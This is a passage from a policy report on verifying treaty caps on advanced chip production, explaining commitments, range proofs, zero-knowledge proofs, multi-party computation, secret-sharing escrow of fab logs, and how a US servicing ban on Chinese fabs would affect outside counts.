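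The foundry and the verifier can jointly choose which log entries to check, using a cryptographic method that Manuel Blum devised in the early 1980s for tossing a coin by telephone. Once the foundry has sent its root, the verifier commits to a random number. The foundry replies with its own random number, the verifier opens its commitment, and the sum of the two numbers selects the entries. Neither side can steer the result, because each fixes its number without knowing the other's. A verifier that dislikes the sum could refuse to open its commitment, so the treaty would have to count that as forfeiting the check. The verifier would also need a small quota of targeted questions for cases like scanner 7.

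Opening one log entry can reveal information about adjacent entries. In Perry's example, Russia asks where an American warhead was and what was being done to it. The United States answers that it was undergoing maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas, and the answer includes a link to the previous entry. Russia can then infer from the treaty's rules on the order of events that the previous entry was also at Pantex and marked the warhead as inactive, although the United States never opened that entry.

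Chipmaking follows a stricter order than warhead maintenance. A reticle identifies the chip layer, and opening two entries from the same lot shows how long the steps between them took. Suppose a site makes five products in equal numbers, each with 72 passes, and opens a sample of 300 complete entries a month. The sample would reveal the dose and focus for about 57 per cent of the 360 different passes in the first month, and for almost certainly all of them within a year. Routine openings should therefore stop at the outer layer of each entry.

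Opening fewer entries also helps, but it slows detection. At 25 entries a month instead of 300, it takes a year rather than a month to reach a 95 per cent chance of catching a site that falsifies 1 per cent of its entries. By then the site could have made 3,600 undeclared wafers.

### Signed hashes from a data centre

Cankaya's working paper avoids most of this leakage because the verifier never sees an opened record. It concerns AI data centres, where an agreement might restrict which models a company runs and for what purpose. Network taps attached to the cables would hash all traffic and send the verifier only signed hashes. The data centre's owner would keep the original traffic on site. A splitter in the fibre would give the owner an identical copy of whatever the taps sent, so it could recalculate the hashes and check that the taps sent nothing else.

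At any later time, the verifier could challenge a random selection of hashes. The owner would feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers in its own building, some trusted by one side and some by the other. The computers would check the data against the hashes, re-run the declared AI computation, apply the agreed rules and compare their verdicts. They would release only the verdict. Because the evidence stays available, the verifier could recheck old records with better software, so a cheat would have to guess what future software might detect.

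Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the owner can't produce the data, or the data don't match the hash, the owner has failed the challenge. If the re-run gives a different result, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the two sides investigate. If the computers disagree with each other, they release nothing and the disagreement triggers an investigation. He worries that a cheat could blame every anomaly on a malfunction, and that a verifier would wreck the agreement by treating every malfunction as cheating. A device can also leak one bit of information by failing on purpose, so he proposes a limit on faults. He does not specify a procedure for settling such cases.

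The design would be weaker in a fab because nobody can expose the same wafer again to check the log, as they could rerun a calculation to check its result. The position of the taps does carry over. A verifier's device on the cable between the scanner and the foundry's computers could hash each entry before the foundry had a chance to edit it.

### A fingerprint of every chip TSMC has made

A chipmaker could also commit to a record of its finished chips. The fingerprint Cankaya wants TSMC to publish would be the root of a Merkle tree of its chip identifiers, with a new root for each batch. The method resembles Certificate Transparency, a public record of website security certificates that has logged over 2.5 billion of them since 2013. His immediate concern is smuggling. In December 2025 American authorities shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of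 Nvidia chips to China. An employee who can photograph trade secrets could perhaps also delete smuggled chips from a production database. Once TSMC had published a root, any such deletion would be detectable.

Cankaya wants TSMC to start now because people will trust a record more if it dates from before a dispute. The tree would show that TSMC had recorded a given chip by a given date and hadn't changed the record since. It wouldn't show where the chip went, as he acknowledges. It also wouldn't show how many chips exist until TSMC opened it to inspectors, since outsiders would see only roots for batches of unknown size.

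Cankaya calls it somewhat contrived to suppose that TSMC's original record was false, because TSMC would have had to make unregistered chips before any government had much reason to want them. That argument is reasonable for chips from past years but less reassuring for chips made under a treaty, because a cap would give governments a reason to want unregistered production from the day they agreed to it.

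### Records that were false from the start

A commitment proves that nobody has changed the records since the foundry committed to them. If the foundry deleted 10,000 passes from its log at noon and committed at one o'clock, every later opening would succeed. Perry's system has the same weakness and relies on the American and Russian inventory databases being accurate. He argues that both countries need correct records to avoid losing track of a weapon, and that foreign intelligence might expose a fake set. A foundry's engineers also need an accurate log, but the foundry could keep one for them and commit to a copy from which software had removed certain lots.

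Cities face a similar problem with ride-hailing companies, some of which once used software to hide their activity from American officials. *Trust but Verify* (Tsao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a company commit to its trip data with a Merkle tree and that the city check the commitment against outside evidence. To expose missing trips, each rider receives a signed receipt, pays only if it is valid, and can ask for proof that the trip is in the tree. If the company can't supply the proof, the rider can report the company for a reward, and the company pays a fine. To detect invented trips, the city counts passenger-carrying traffic on its roads and compares the total with the company's.

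The receipts that Tsao and colleagues describe rely on riders being honest. A foundry's customers might not be, especially if the same government backed both them and the foundry. Chips in circulation could serve as receipts that don't depend on the customer. An inspector could buy an AI accelerator, read the lot and wafer number from its identifier, and ask the foundry to prove that the lot's exposures are in the committed logs. If they aren't, the foundry has hidden production. The foundry could give hidden chips the identifiers of declared ones, but then two chips with the same identifier might turn up. The method doesn't work for chips that a government keeps in a warehouse.

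Once a cap is in force, invented entries seem a smaller worry than missing ones, because a foundry has no reason to exaggerate its output. But if negotiators plan to base the cap on past output, a foundry would gain from padding its logs in the years before the treaty, and committing to those logs early would make the padding permanent. Inspectors could check for padding by comparing the logs with the tool maker's own records of how long each scanner ran.

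## Proving and comparing totals without showing the entries

A hash commitment makes later changes to a log entry detectable, but hashes of separate entries can't be added to produce a commitment to their total. A foundry that relied on them alone would have to reveal every entry to prove its monthly total. In 1991 Torben Pedersen published a type of commitment that can be added this way, and later methods build on it to prove that a total is under a cap without revealing the total. The mathematics below is standard, but its application to scanners is inference and the production figures are illustrative.

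### Adding up sealed counts

The two sides agree on a large prime number p and two other numbers, g and h. To commit to a count m, the foundry picks a random number r and calculates

C = g^m × h^r mod p

where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents:

C₁ × C₂ = g^(m₁ + m₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂) mod p

The product is a commitment to the sum of the counts, and the sum of the random numbers opens it.

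This can be checked with small numbers, such as p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3. Suppose one machine made 3 passes and another made 2, and the foundry picked the random numbers 4 and 6. The first commitment is 2³ × 3⁴ = 648, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. The second is 2² × 3⁶ = 2,916, which leaves 18. The product of these remainders, 4 × 18 = 72, leaves 3. Committing directly to the total of 5 passes with the random number 10, the sum of 4 and 6, gives 2⁵ × 3¹⁰ = 1,889,568, which also leaves 3.

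Now suppose that three scanners made 41,200, 38,900 and 40,150 passes in a month. The foundry sends the verifier one commitment for each. It then reveals the total, 120,250, and the sum of the three random numbers, R. The verifier checks that

C₁ × C₂ × C₃ = g^120,250 × h^R mod p

and never sees the count for any one machine.

The hiding is perfect. Even unlimited computing power would not help a rival, because for every possible count there is some random number that gives the same C. The binding is weaker, because a foundry that knew which power of g equals h could open its commitments to any count it liked. In the tiny example, 3 is the remainder of 2⁸. Anyone who knows that can open the first commitment, 4, as a count of zero with the random number 3, since 2⁰ × 3³ = 27 also leaves a remainder of 4. Ordinary computers can't find the matching power when p is large enough. *Performance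 Analysis of Secure and Private Billing Protocols for Smart Metering* describes values of p with 2,048 binary digits or more. The treaty parties would also have to generate g and h in a way that neither could rig, for example by hashing an agreed public phrase.

A large quantum computer could find the power, which would let a foundry forge openings from then on but would not reveal past counts. Foundries would be content with that, but a verifier would want to finish checking old totals before such machines exist.

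### Stopping a negative entry

Commitments add up correctly even when one of the entries is impossible. Suppose the cap for a site is 110,000 passes, and three of its scanners made 120,250 passes while a fourth on its register stood idle all month. If the foundry commits to −10,250 passes for the idle scanner, the four commitments multiply to a valid commitment to 110,000. The commitments don't reveal the cheating, because a commitment to a negative number looks like any other.

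A range proof closes this gap by showing that a committed number lies between two limits without revealing it. The simplest kind uses binary digits. A scanner that handles 150 wafers an hour can't make more than 108,000 passes in a 30-day month, and 17 binary digits can represent any number up to 131,071. The foundry commits to each digit separately and proves that each one is 0 or 1. The verifier raises the digit commitments to the powers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, multiplies the results, and checks that they give the machine's original commitment. This shows that the committed number is between 0 and 131,071, so it can't be negative.

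Proving that a hidden digit is 0 or 1 takes a trick. If the digit is 0, its commitment D is simply h^s for some random number s. If it is 1, then D ÷ g is h^s. To prove that it knows the s behind D = h^s, the foundry would go through these steps with the verifier:

1. The foundry picks a random number k and sends t = h^k.
2. The verifier sends back a random challenge c.
3. The foundry sends z = k + c × s.
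4. The verifier checks that h^z = t × D^c.

The verifier can't extract s from z, because k masks it. A foundry that didn't know s could pass only by guessing c in advance, then picking z and computing a t to match. The proof for a digit uses this fact. The foundry runs the steps twice in parallel, for D and for D ÷ g, and may split the verifier's challenge between the two runs however it likes. It chooses one part before seeing the challenge, which lets it fake the run for the false case. The challenge then determines the other part, so the foundry must know the real s to complete the other run. The verifier can't tell which run was fake.

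In practice the foundry would replace the verifier's challenge with a hash of its own first message, so it could send the whole proof at once. Newer range proofs are also much smaller. Bulletproofs, one of the methods Tsao and colleagues list for their ride-hailing scheme, produce range proofs of less than a kilobyte.

The same tool can keep the total itself secret. Dividing g^N by the commitment to the total gives a commitment to the difference between the cap N and the total. With a cap of 125,000, the total for the three scanners above is 4,750 passes below the cap. The foundry gives a range proof that the difference isn't negative, and the verifier learns only that the site kept to its limit. A government that regards its chip output as strategic would want this secrecy. Each scanner could also have its own cap and range proof.

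A foundry could also prove that its average time per pass was between 15 and 35 seconds, and reveal neither its passes nor its hours. If W is the committed number of passes and T the committed exposure time in seconds, the two claims are

T − 15 × W ≥ 0 and 35 × W − T ≥ 0

The verifier can calculate commitments to both differences from the commitments to W and T, and the foundry supplies a range proof for each difference. A rival who saw these proofs could not run the dose calculation without knowing either total.

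### Private electricity bills

Researchers first worked out this kind of reporting in detail for household electricity. Smart meters record consumption at short intervals so that utilities can charge more at busy times. The readings also show when people are at home, when they eat and, in some households, when they pray or fast. Privacy objections had already threatened plans for compulsory smart meters in the Netherlands when Rial and Danezis (2010), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering*, argued that a utility can bill correctly without the readings.

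In one design for household utility meters, the meter commits to each reading and signs the commitment together with a counter that goes up by one each time. The householder's computer or phone calculates the bill and sends it to the utility with the signed commitments. If the price depends only on the time of day, the utility raises each commitment to the power of the price at that time and multiplies the results. The product is a commitment to the total bill, which the householder opens so the utility can check the amount. The counter shows whether any reading is missing. More complicated tariffs, such as a higher rate above some threshold, also need zero-knowledge proofs.

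The simple version needs little communication or computation. In Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering* (2016), a guide for meter makers, the meter sends only encrypted readings and a signature for each batch. The householder's device rebuilds the commitments, which are 256 bytes for each 4-byte reading, so the meter does not have to send them. In OWASP's *Engineering privacy-friendly computations* (2014), a set of slides, Danezis estimates that a single processor core could process all of the United Kingdom's bills in 12 days. With about 27 million households, that is roughly 40 milliseconds each.

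In a treaty, weights would take the place of prices. Negotiators might decide that one EUV pass counts as much as four immersion DUV passes. The site that makes 600,000 EUV passes and 825,000 immersion passes would then report a weighted total of 3,225,000, and the verifier would not learn how many passes each kind of machine made. One cap could cover both kinds, although the foundry could then shift production from one to the other.

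The utility can rely on the meter's readings because the meter is a sealed device that a public authority has certified and the householder doesn't control. But a foundry owns its scanners and runs the software that stores their logs. Rial and Danezis also have to assume that the meter doesn't secretly cooperate with the utility, though some variants of their design protect the householder even if it does. A foundry would have the same worry if the inspectorate supplied the device that signs its counts, because a device that chose its own random numbers could hide dose settings in them.

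### Proving rules about the whole log

A range proof is a zero-knowledge proof for one narrow kind of statement, but general systems can prove any statement that a computer can check. The two sides first translate the check into a long list of small equations called constraints, each of the form a × b = c. The foundry fills in the values from its secret log. Software then produces a short proof that every equation holds, which the verifier can check without seeing the values.

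With a commitment for each machine, range proofs can show that no machine exceeded its cap. A general proof could show this directly from the log's Merkle root. It could also show that the entries under that root add up to the committed total, that no scanner exposed two wafers at once, that no lot was in two machines at the same time, and that each exposure lasted about as long as its dose requires. These checks would reveal no settings to the verifier and would make a log harder to forge, but they would not detect false logs that software had made consistent.

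The rules in Perry's system for nuclear warheads are of this type. Times must move forward, journeys must take a plausible length of time, and dismantlement must happen at a designated site. Recently retired American defence officials who had worked with the American and Russian warhead databases helped write the rules. Each time a warhead moves or undergoes maintenance, its owner sends a commitment to the new record and a proof that the change obeys the rules. Perry and his co-developers demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

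On a rented computer with 64 gigabytes of memory, each proof took about 33 minutes, after four and a half minutes of preparation. The proof was 384 bytes long, and checking it took under 25 milliseconds. The party with the secrets does almost all the computation, so an inspectorate with a small budget could afford to check the proofs.

Proving every exposure pass separately, as for a warhead, would be impractical. At 33 minutes each, a month's 2.2 million passes would keep one such computer busy for 138 years. One proof covering many entries takes far less computation, most of which goes to recalculating the hashes in the Merkle tree. Perry gives about 826,000 constraints for proving that one record is in a tree built with the American standard hash, SHA-256. Poseidon, a hash designed for zero-knowledge proofs, needs less than 1/110 as many in a comparable tree. If the tree is 30 levels deep,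 that comes to about 27,500 constraints per hash for SHA-256 and 240 for Poseidon. Perry's computer handled about 11,800 constraints a second, which gives the following estimates for the illustrative site.

| What one proof covers | Hashes | Time with SHA-256 | Time with Poseidon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day, with a record for each scanner in each ten-minute slot | 9,800 | 6 hours | 3 minutes |
| One day, with a record for each pass | 147,000 | 4 days | 50 minutes |
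| One month, with a record for each pass | 4.4 million | 119 days | 25 hours |

These times cover only the hashing and assume each record is short enough for one hash. Checking the rules would take more time, and a large proof would have to run in pieces to fit in one computer's memory. But software for graphics cards is much faster than the general-purpose tool Perry used, so a daily proof over ten-minute slots looks practical even with a standard hash. Adding a second national hash, as an American–Chinese treaty might, would roughly double the time. The monthly total needs no further large proof. Each daily proof would show that a Pedersen commitment matches that day's log, and the verifier would multiply the 30 commitments to get a commitment to the monthly total.

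Poseidon would save time but give less assurance than SHA-256, because it is much newer and cryptographers have had less time to attack it. Perry's proof system also needs a one-off setup that uses secret numbers, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Governments could generate the numbers jointly, so that a forger would need every participant's part. Tsao and colleagues chose proof systems that don't need such a setup.

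Honest foundries will sometimes break a rule. Perry gives the example of a Russian train that a blizzard delays by 24 hours, past the treaty's limit on journey time. Russia can't prove that the record obeys the rules, so it marks the record as an exception, reveals the explanation and lets the United States accept it or ask a joint commission to investigate. In a fab, a power cut could stop a scanner halfway through a wafer. The treaty would have to limit the number of exceptions, or a foundry could use them to hide whatever it wanted.

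A failed proof is hard to interpret. Tsao and colleagues point out that a city would know a ride-hailing company's answer was invalid, but not whether the company had changed its data, made an arithmetic mistake or failed an outside check. They propose that the company and the city agree in advance on which questions the city may ask, because correct answers to some questions could reveal secrets. A foundry would need the same protection, because twenty yes-or-no answers about whether its total is under different caps would be enough to find any total below a million exactly.

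### Joint totals for several foundries

If a treaty caps a country's total output, someone has to add up figures from competing companies. Secure multi-party computation lets the companies compute the total without showing one another their figures. The simplest method splits each figure into random shares.

Suppose foundries A, B and C made 310, 180 and 110 thousand passes. Each foundry picks two random numbers below 1,000 and chooses a third so that the last three digits of their sum are its own count in thousands. It keeps one of these three shares and sends one to each of the other foundries.

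| Foundry | Its passes (thousands) | Share that A holds | Share that B holds | Share that C holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310 | 412 | 735 | 163 |
| B | 180 | 90 | 655 | 435 |
| C | 110 | 871 | 28 | 211 |
| Last three digits of the column total | | 373 | 418 | 809 |

Each foundry adds up the shares it holds and publishes the last three digits of the sum. The published numbers add up to 1,600, and the last three digits of that, 600, are the joint total. A has seen one share from B and one from C, but each is a random number that by itself gives A no information about the output of the foundry that sent it.

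The foundries could still enter false figures. To prevent this, each one would first publish a Pedersen commitment to its count, and the group would use the same sharing method to add up the random numbers behind the commitments. The verifier would multiply the commitments and check that the joint total and the sum of the random numbers open the product. A foundry that entered different figures in its commitment and the joint calculation would cause the check to fail, though nobody could immediately tell which foundry it was. The last foundry to publish its column total could also work out the answer and then refuse to continue, so the treaty would have to treat a refusal as a violation.

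### Danish sugar beet and Boston wages

In January 2008, Danish farmers used multi-party computation to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. The farmers did not want their bids to reveal to Danisco, the only company that bought beet in Denmark, how cheaply they could produce. Danisco did not want the growers' association to run the auction alone. About 1,200 farmers submitted bids, each stating how much they would buy or sell at some 4,000 possible prices. Danisco, the association and a research group each ran one of three servers, and no single server could read the bids. The servers added up supply and demand at each price and found the price at which they matched. The calculation took about 30 minutes, and the farmers traded contracts for around 25,000 tonnes.

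The Boston Women's Workforce Council used a simpler version to measure the pay gap between men and women across the city's employers. Companies entered their pay totals by sex, ethnic group and job type on a web page, which split each figure into two shares, one for Boston University and one that only the council could read. In 2017 the study covered 114 employers with about 167,000 employees. A computer can add up that many figures in seconds. The main difficulties were persuading companies to take part and getting their spreadsheets right, since nobody could look at an individual entry to find a mistake. Tsao and colleagues point to open-source software from the same research as a tool for extending their scheme to several ride-hailing companies.

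In both cases, the published result covered enough participants, 1,200 farmers or 114 employers, to hide each one's figures. A chip treaty would lack this protection because very few companies make advanced chips. With only two or three in a country, subtraction would expose individual figures, as it can with ASML's High-NA totals. Multi-party computation can't prevent this, because it protects only the steps that lead to the result.

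The computation could reveal only whether the foundries' combined total was under the cap. This needs a secure comparison as well as addition, but would be easy for so few numbers. If two foundries together stay under a cap of 500,000 passes and one of them made 310,000, however, it knows that the other made fewer than 190,000. The computation could also add random noise that no participant sees. Tsao and colleagues describe such a design, in which the parties toss coins jointly to generate the noise. Joint tossing would stop a foundry from redrawing the noise until it got a low number, but the noise would still hide illegal wafers along with legal ones. For two or three foundries, it would probably be better to give each company's figure to the inspectorate and publish nothing.

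### Matching the foundry's count with someone else's

All these proofs concern numbers that the foundry supplied. The verifier can learn more if a second party counts the same passes and the two figures agree. Neither figure has to leave its owner in readable form. A comparison between a foundry and the company that services its scanners could work like this:

1. The foundry sends the verifier a commitment to its count, F.
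2. The tool maker sends the verifier a signed commitment to its own count, T.
3. The tool maker gives the foundry T and the random number behind it.
4. The foundry proves that F − T lies within an agreed tolerance.

The verifier can calculate a commitment to F − T by dividing one commitment by the other, so an ordinary range proof can show that the difference is within the tolerance. Suppose the foundry commits to F = 120,250 passes, the tool maker commits to T = 121,100, and the tolerance is 1,200. The difference is −850, so the proof succeeds. If the foundry had left out 6,000 passes, it could not produce a valid proof. The foundry must commit before it sees T, since otherwise it could pick the lowest figure that passes.

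Showing T to the foundry could help it cheat. If the tool maker's system regularly misses 3 per cent of passes, a dishonest foundry would learn how much it could hide next month. The foundry and the tool maker could instead run a secure comparison. The computer scientist Andrew Yao described the basic problem in 1982, using two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their wealth. For two numbers of this size, modern software should take well under a second. A foundry could still test the limit by hiding a little more each month until a comparison failed, so a failure would have to lead to an inspection.

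Some tolerance is unavoidable because the foundry and the tool maker might treat an interrupted pass differently or close the month at slightly different times. Tsao and colleagues face the same problem with satellite positioning errors when they compare a company's trips with roadside counts, and they accept any difference below a fixed percentage. At the illustrative site, a foundry that used all of a 1 per cent allowance every month would gain 3,600 wafers a year. Honest errors partly cancel out over time but steady cheating accumulates, so the verifier could multiply the twelve monthly differences and apply a tighter limit to the year. If the monthly errors are independent, a yearly tolerance of about 0.3 per cent would be as fair as 1 per cent a month, and it would limit the gain to about 1,080 wafers.

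Possible outside records differ in how well they match a count of passes:

- **The tool maker's service data** comes closest. An engineer who visits a scanner could read its lifetime counter, much as a mechanic notes a car's mileage. If the counter rose by 91,500 between two visits, the foundry would have to prove that its sealed slots for the same period add up to about 91,500. It would do no harm if the visits fell at irregular times, because the verifier can multiply any run of slot commitments. The foundry controls the building and the network, so a counter that an engineer reads in person is better evidence than a file that passes through the foundry's computers.
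- **Wafer purchases** are harder to falsify without a supplier's help, and a handful of companies make most of the world's 300-millimetre wafers. They could add up their deliveries to a fab with the share method, so that the verifier would see the sum and not each supplier's sales. But a delivery of 30,000 wafers is consistent with 450,000 EUV passes if each wafer needs 15, or 750,000 if each needs 25. Wafers also sit in storage, and fabs polish test wafers and use them again. Purchases would be a reasonable check on a cap on finished wafers and a poor one on passes.
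- **Power readings** show when a scanner was busy but also when it stopped. Tsao and colleagues designed their roadside sensors to avoid a similar leak. The city designs the sensors, the company inspects them, and they transmit only with permission from both. After the company has committed to its data, the sensors send encrypted counts to one sensor that the two sides pick at random. That sensor reports the sum, and the others erase their records. Meters on 34 scanners could report a site's total busy hours in the same way.

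The value of a match between two records depends on how independent they are. A tool maker that wants to keep a large customer has a reason to overlook discrepancies, and a wafer supplier may belong to the same state as the foundry.

### How a servicing ban would affect the second count

In China the tool maker's count may soon become harder to obtain. The MATCH Act would tighten American controls on chipmaking equipment and press the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. American toolmakers already cannot legally service equipment in China's advanced fabs, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. The version of the bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would have stopped them. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that this version named five Chinese companies, including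 SMIC and Huawei, and set a presumption that Washington would refuse licences for servicing, spare parts and technical support at any of their plants.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026 but had not passed. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The text had become milder, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. The two chambers had also set different deadlines for allies, which *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the measure by Amuse on X, gives as 150 days in the Senate version, with one possible extension of up to 90, and 240 days in the House version. The Dutch government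 rejects the bill, and its prime minister planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

Nobody in this debate seems to have considered verification, so what follows is inference. If Washington refused permission, ASML's engineers would stop visiting, and its remote connection would probably close as well. The machines would keep printing for some time, but IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that yields would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. During that period, a verifier would have lost its best outside count while most of the capacity remained. As yields fell, the same number of passes would also produce fewer working chips, so passes would become a less reliable measure of chip output.

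Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites a pseudonymous lithography specialist who expects that servicing would then pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that could hire ASML's local staff, take scanners apart and mine their data. Critics quoted in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) likewise warn that Chinese chipmakers might modify and copy the machines. A Chinese servicing company could still supply a second count, but a foreign government that suspected Beijing would have little reason to believe that count, or a counter inside a scanner that local engineers had rebuilt.

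The licensing version allows more options. The United States could permit visits in which an ASML engineer reads the counters but does no repairs, or allow servicing on condition that the foundry takes part in private comparisons. China might reject both. Its officials could reasonably see ASML as an arm of American policy once Washington decided which machines the company could work on, and a foundry might close the remote connection itself. According to IO+, new Chinese decrees this year also let Beijing severely punish foreign firms that drop contracts because of another country's sanctions, so ASML could face penalties in one country for obeying the other.

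Supporters of the bill make the serious argument that servicing helps China build the capacity that a treaty would later have to measure. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu 2026) argues that continued servicing also speeds up China's development of its own lithography machines. Nick Brown told ChinaTalk that the United States has leverage over chips that it exports or rents out remotely, but very little over chips that China makes with its own supply chain. Someone who expects no treaty loses nothing by giving up the service data, but the data is worth more than it looks to someone who wants a treaty, since it covers most of the roughly 340 DUV machines that produce or could produce China's advanced chips.

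Its value will shrink whatever Congress does. Chiu reports that leading Chinese chipmakers may receive a domestically built immersion scanner by the end of 2026. No foreign company will hold service records for such machines, so verifiers would have to rely on wafers, power use or their own instruments. ASML's existing records can't be recreated later. If they include pass counts, ASML could commit now to the totals for each machine in China without revealing them. If a treaty then based its cap on past output, verifiers could check a Chinese foundry's claims about 2026 against those totals, even if no ASML engineer had entered the fab since.

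## Keeping detailed records sealed under joint control

Private comparisons can show that a foundry's total is wrong, but not why. If the foundry's count and the tool maker's count differ by 6,000 passes, someone has to read the log to find out whether a counter failed or the foundry hid 300 wafers. A cryptographic commitment to the log doesn't help if the foundry refuses to open it. Philippe and colleagues call their scheme for North Korea an escrow, but even that scheme leaves the records with North Korea.

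An escrow in the stricter sense seals the log in advance and gives other parties enough control to open it without the foundry. The design below combines general cryptography with inference about fabs, and its production figures are illustrative. The closest real test is a 2021 arrangement between Iran and the IAEA, which left more than a year of recordings that inspectors appear never to have read.

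### Sealing a day's log

A foundry could seal each day's log in four steps:

1. At midnight its software closes the log and sends the verifier the Merkle root.
2. The software encrypts the log with a new random key, 256 binary digits long.
3. It splits the key into shares and sends one to each of several holders.
4. It stores the encrypted log at the fab, in a neutral store abroad, or in both.

After a successful challenge, enough holders hand in their shares for inspectors to rebuild the key, decrypt the log and check it against the root. Without earlier checks, nobody would know until then if the foundry had encrypted meaningless data. Inspectors should therefore open a few random slots every month, only far enough to see whether a scanner was busy, and treat a file that won't decrypt as a violation.

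Foundries will want to keep the encrypted log at the fab, but a foundry could destroy a log kept there, or its government could refuse to let inspectors in. Neither could destroy a copy held abroad, but staff at the storage site might pass it to a rival, who could keep it until someone broke the encryption.

### Splitting a key among several holders

Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method of secret sharing in 1979. Suppose the key is 42 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The foundry picks a random slope, say 7, and draws the line

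y = 42 + 7 × x

Each holder gets the height of the line at one point.

| Holder | x | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49 |
| 2 | 2 | 56 |
| 3 | 3 | 63 |

Two points determine a line, and the key is the line's height at x = 0. Holders 1 and 2 see the line rise by 7 in one step, so its height at x = 0 is 49 − 7 = 42. Holders 1 and 3 see a rise of 14 in two steps, or 7 per step, which also gives 49 − 7 = 42. Holders 2 and 3 see a rise of 7 in one step, so they go back two steps from 56 and get 56 − 14 = 42.

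A line of any slope can pass through a single share. In ordinary arithmetic, though, a holder who knew that the slope was positive could still tell that the key was below 49. Real systems prevent this by keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime number. With the prime 101, every possible key from 0 to 100 fits the share 49 equally well. A key of 60, for example, would need a slope of 90, since 60 + 90 = 150, which leaves a remainder of 49. To require three holders instead of two, the foundry uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

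A dishonest holder could prevent the log from being decrypted. If holder 2 handed in 57 instead of 56, holders 1 and 2 would calculate a key of 41 instead of 42. Pedersen devised his commitments to solve this problem. The foundry publishes one commitment to the key and one to the slope. Holder 3 multiplies the commitment to the key by the cube of the commitment to the slope, which gives a commitment to 42 + 3 × 7 = 63, and checks its own share against the result. Inspectors can repeat the check on each share handed in to identify any holder who lied.

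### Who should hold the shares

If k of n holders must agree, any k of them can open the log and any n − k + 1 can block it. Whatever the threshold, either the holders outside the foundry and its government have enough shares to open the log by themselves, or the foundry and its government can veto every opening. Negotiators can only decide how many outsiders would have to conspire to open the log.

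| Holders, and how many must agree | Who can block an opening | Who can open the log behind the foundry's back |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry, host state, inspectorate: all three | Any one of them | Nobody |
| Foundry, host state, inspectorate: any two | Any two, such as the foundry and its government | Host state and inspectorate |
| Host state, rival state, inspectorate: any two | Any two | Any two, such as the rival and the inspectorate |
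| Host state, rival state, inspectorate, two neutral states: any three | Any three | Any three |
| The same five: any four | Any two | Any four |

There is little reason to give a foundry a share of the decryption key, because it already has its own log and a share would only give it a say in whether others may read it. The host state has a better claim, because it can object if the inspectorate abuses its powers, but it may also be helping the foundry cheat. A rival state would want a share so that the other holders couldn't quietly agree to ignore a violation. In a treaty between the United States and China, each government could hold a share for the other's logs, and a government that leaked the other's logs could expect retaliation.

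The arrangement with five holders, any three of whom can open the log, looks like the best compromise. The host state would need two allies to block a justified opening, and the rival would need two to open the log in secret. The log could still be opened if two shares were lost. But suitable neutral states are scarce. The Netherlands and Japan would be poor choices because their companies sell equipment to foundries, and the Tokyo Electron case shows what a toolmaker might do with process data. The inspectorate should split its share among several officials, since a single employee smuggled files out of the OPCW.

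### Rules for opening the seal

The trigger for opening the log should be something both sides can check without it, such as two counts that differ by more than the agreed tolerance, a failed proof, or power readings showing that a scanner ran in a slot the foundry had declared empty. The foundry would then have a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, to explain the discrepancy or open the relevant entries itself. If it did neither, the holders would have to hand in their shares.

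If opening the records required a vote, a few friendly governments could protect a cheat. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. An escrow could copy this rule, but foundries would want an annual limit on challenges. Otherwise, a hostile government might press a tool maker to report a false count as a way to get access to the log.

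A few named inspectors from countries with no advanced foundry could read the log in a room without phones or network connections. They would report whether the declared count was right and, if not, how far off it was. The rival state would receive only this answer. In a stricter version, sealed equipment would read the log instead of the inspectors.

The foundry could use a separate key for each layer of each slot, so that holders could release the pass count for scanner 7 at 3:10 a.m. and keep everything else sealed. If one key covered a whole day, resolving a dispute over ten minutes would expose that day's records for all 34 scanners. The illustrative site has 4,896 slots a day with four layers each, or 19,584 keys. At 32 bytes per share, each holder would receive only about 630 kilobytes a day. The layers could also have different thresholds, such as requiring three of the five holders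 to open pass counts and all five to open dose.

The holders could keep the keys to the pass counts for as long as undeclared chips might still be in use. They could delete the keys to the dose and focus settings once the verifier accepts the year's total, except those for slots under challenge.

Nobody can prove that every copy of a file has been deleted. It is easier to destroy the encryption key, which makes every copy of the encrypted file useless. If five parties each hold a share of the key and any three shares can reconstruct it, the log becomes unreadable once any three parties have destroyed their shares, even if the other two secretly keep theirs. Those three could also destroy evidence too early, so there is reason to seal each share in a tamper-resistant device and erase it only in front of the other parties.

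**What happens when someone leaves.** A holder that leaves the treaty takes its share with it. The others can make that share useless by adding a random line that starts at zero to the original line. In the example above, they could add 5 × x, which changes the shares to 54, 66 and 78 but still gives 42. If holder 3 left with its old share of 63 and combined it with holder 1's new share of 54, the result would be 49.5 instead of 42. The method works only if the remaining holders destroy their old shares.

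The problem is more serious when the inspected state leaves, because that is when other governments most want to read its logs. The treaty would have to specify whether they may still open records from its years of membership. A dispute over the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief shows what can go wrong. The United States left that deal in 2018. As Davenport (2021) recounts in *Iran, IAEA Reach Monitoring Agreement*, it later tried to bring back UN sanctions through a clause written so that nobody could veto its use. The Security Council rejected the attempt because only parties to the deal could use the clause.

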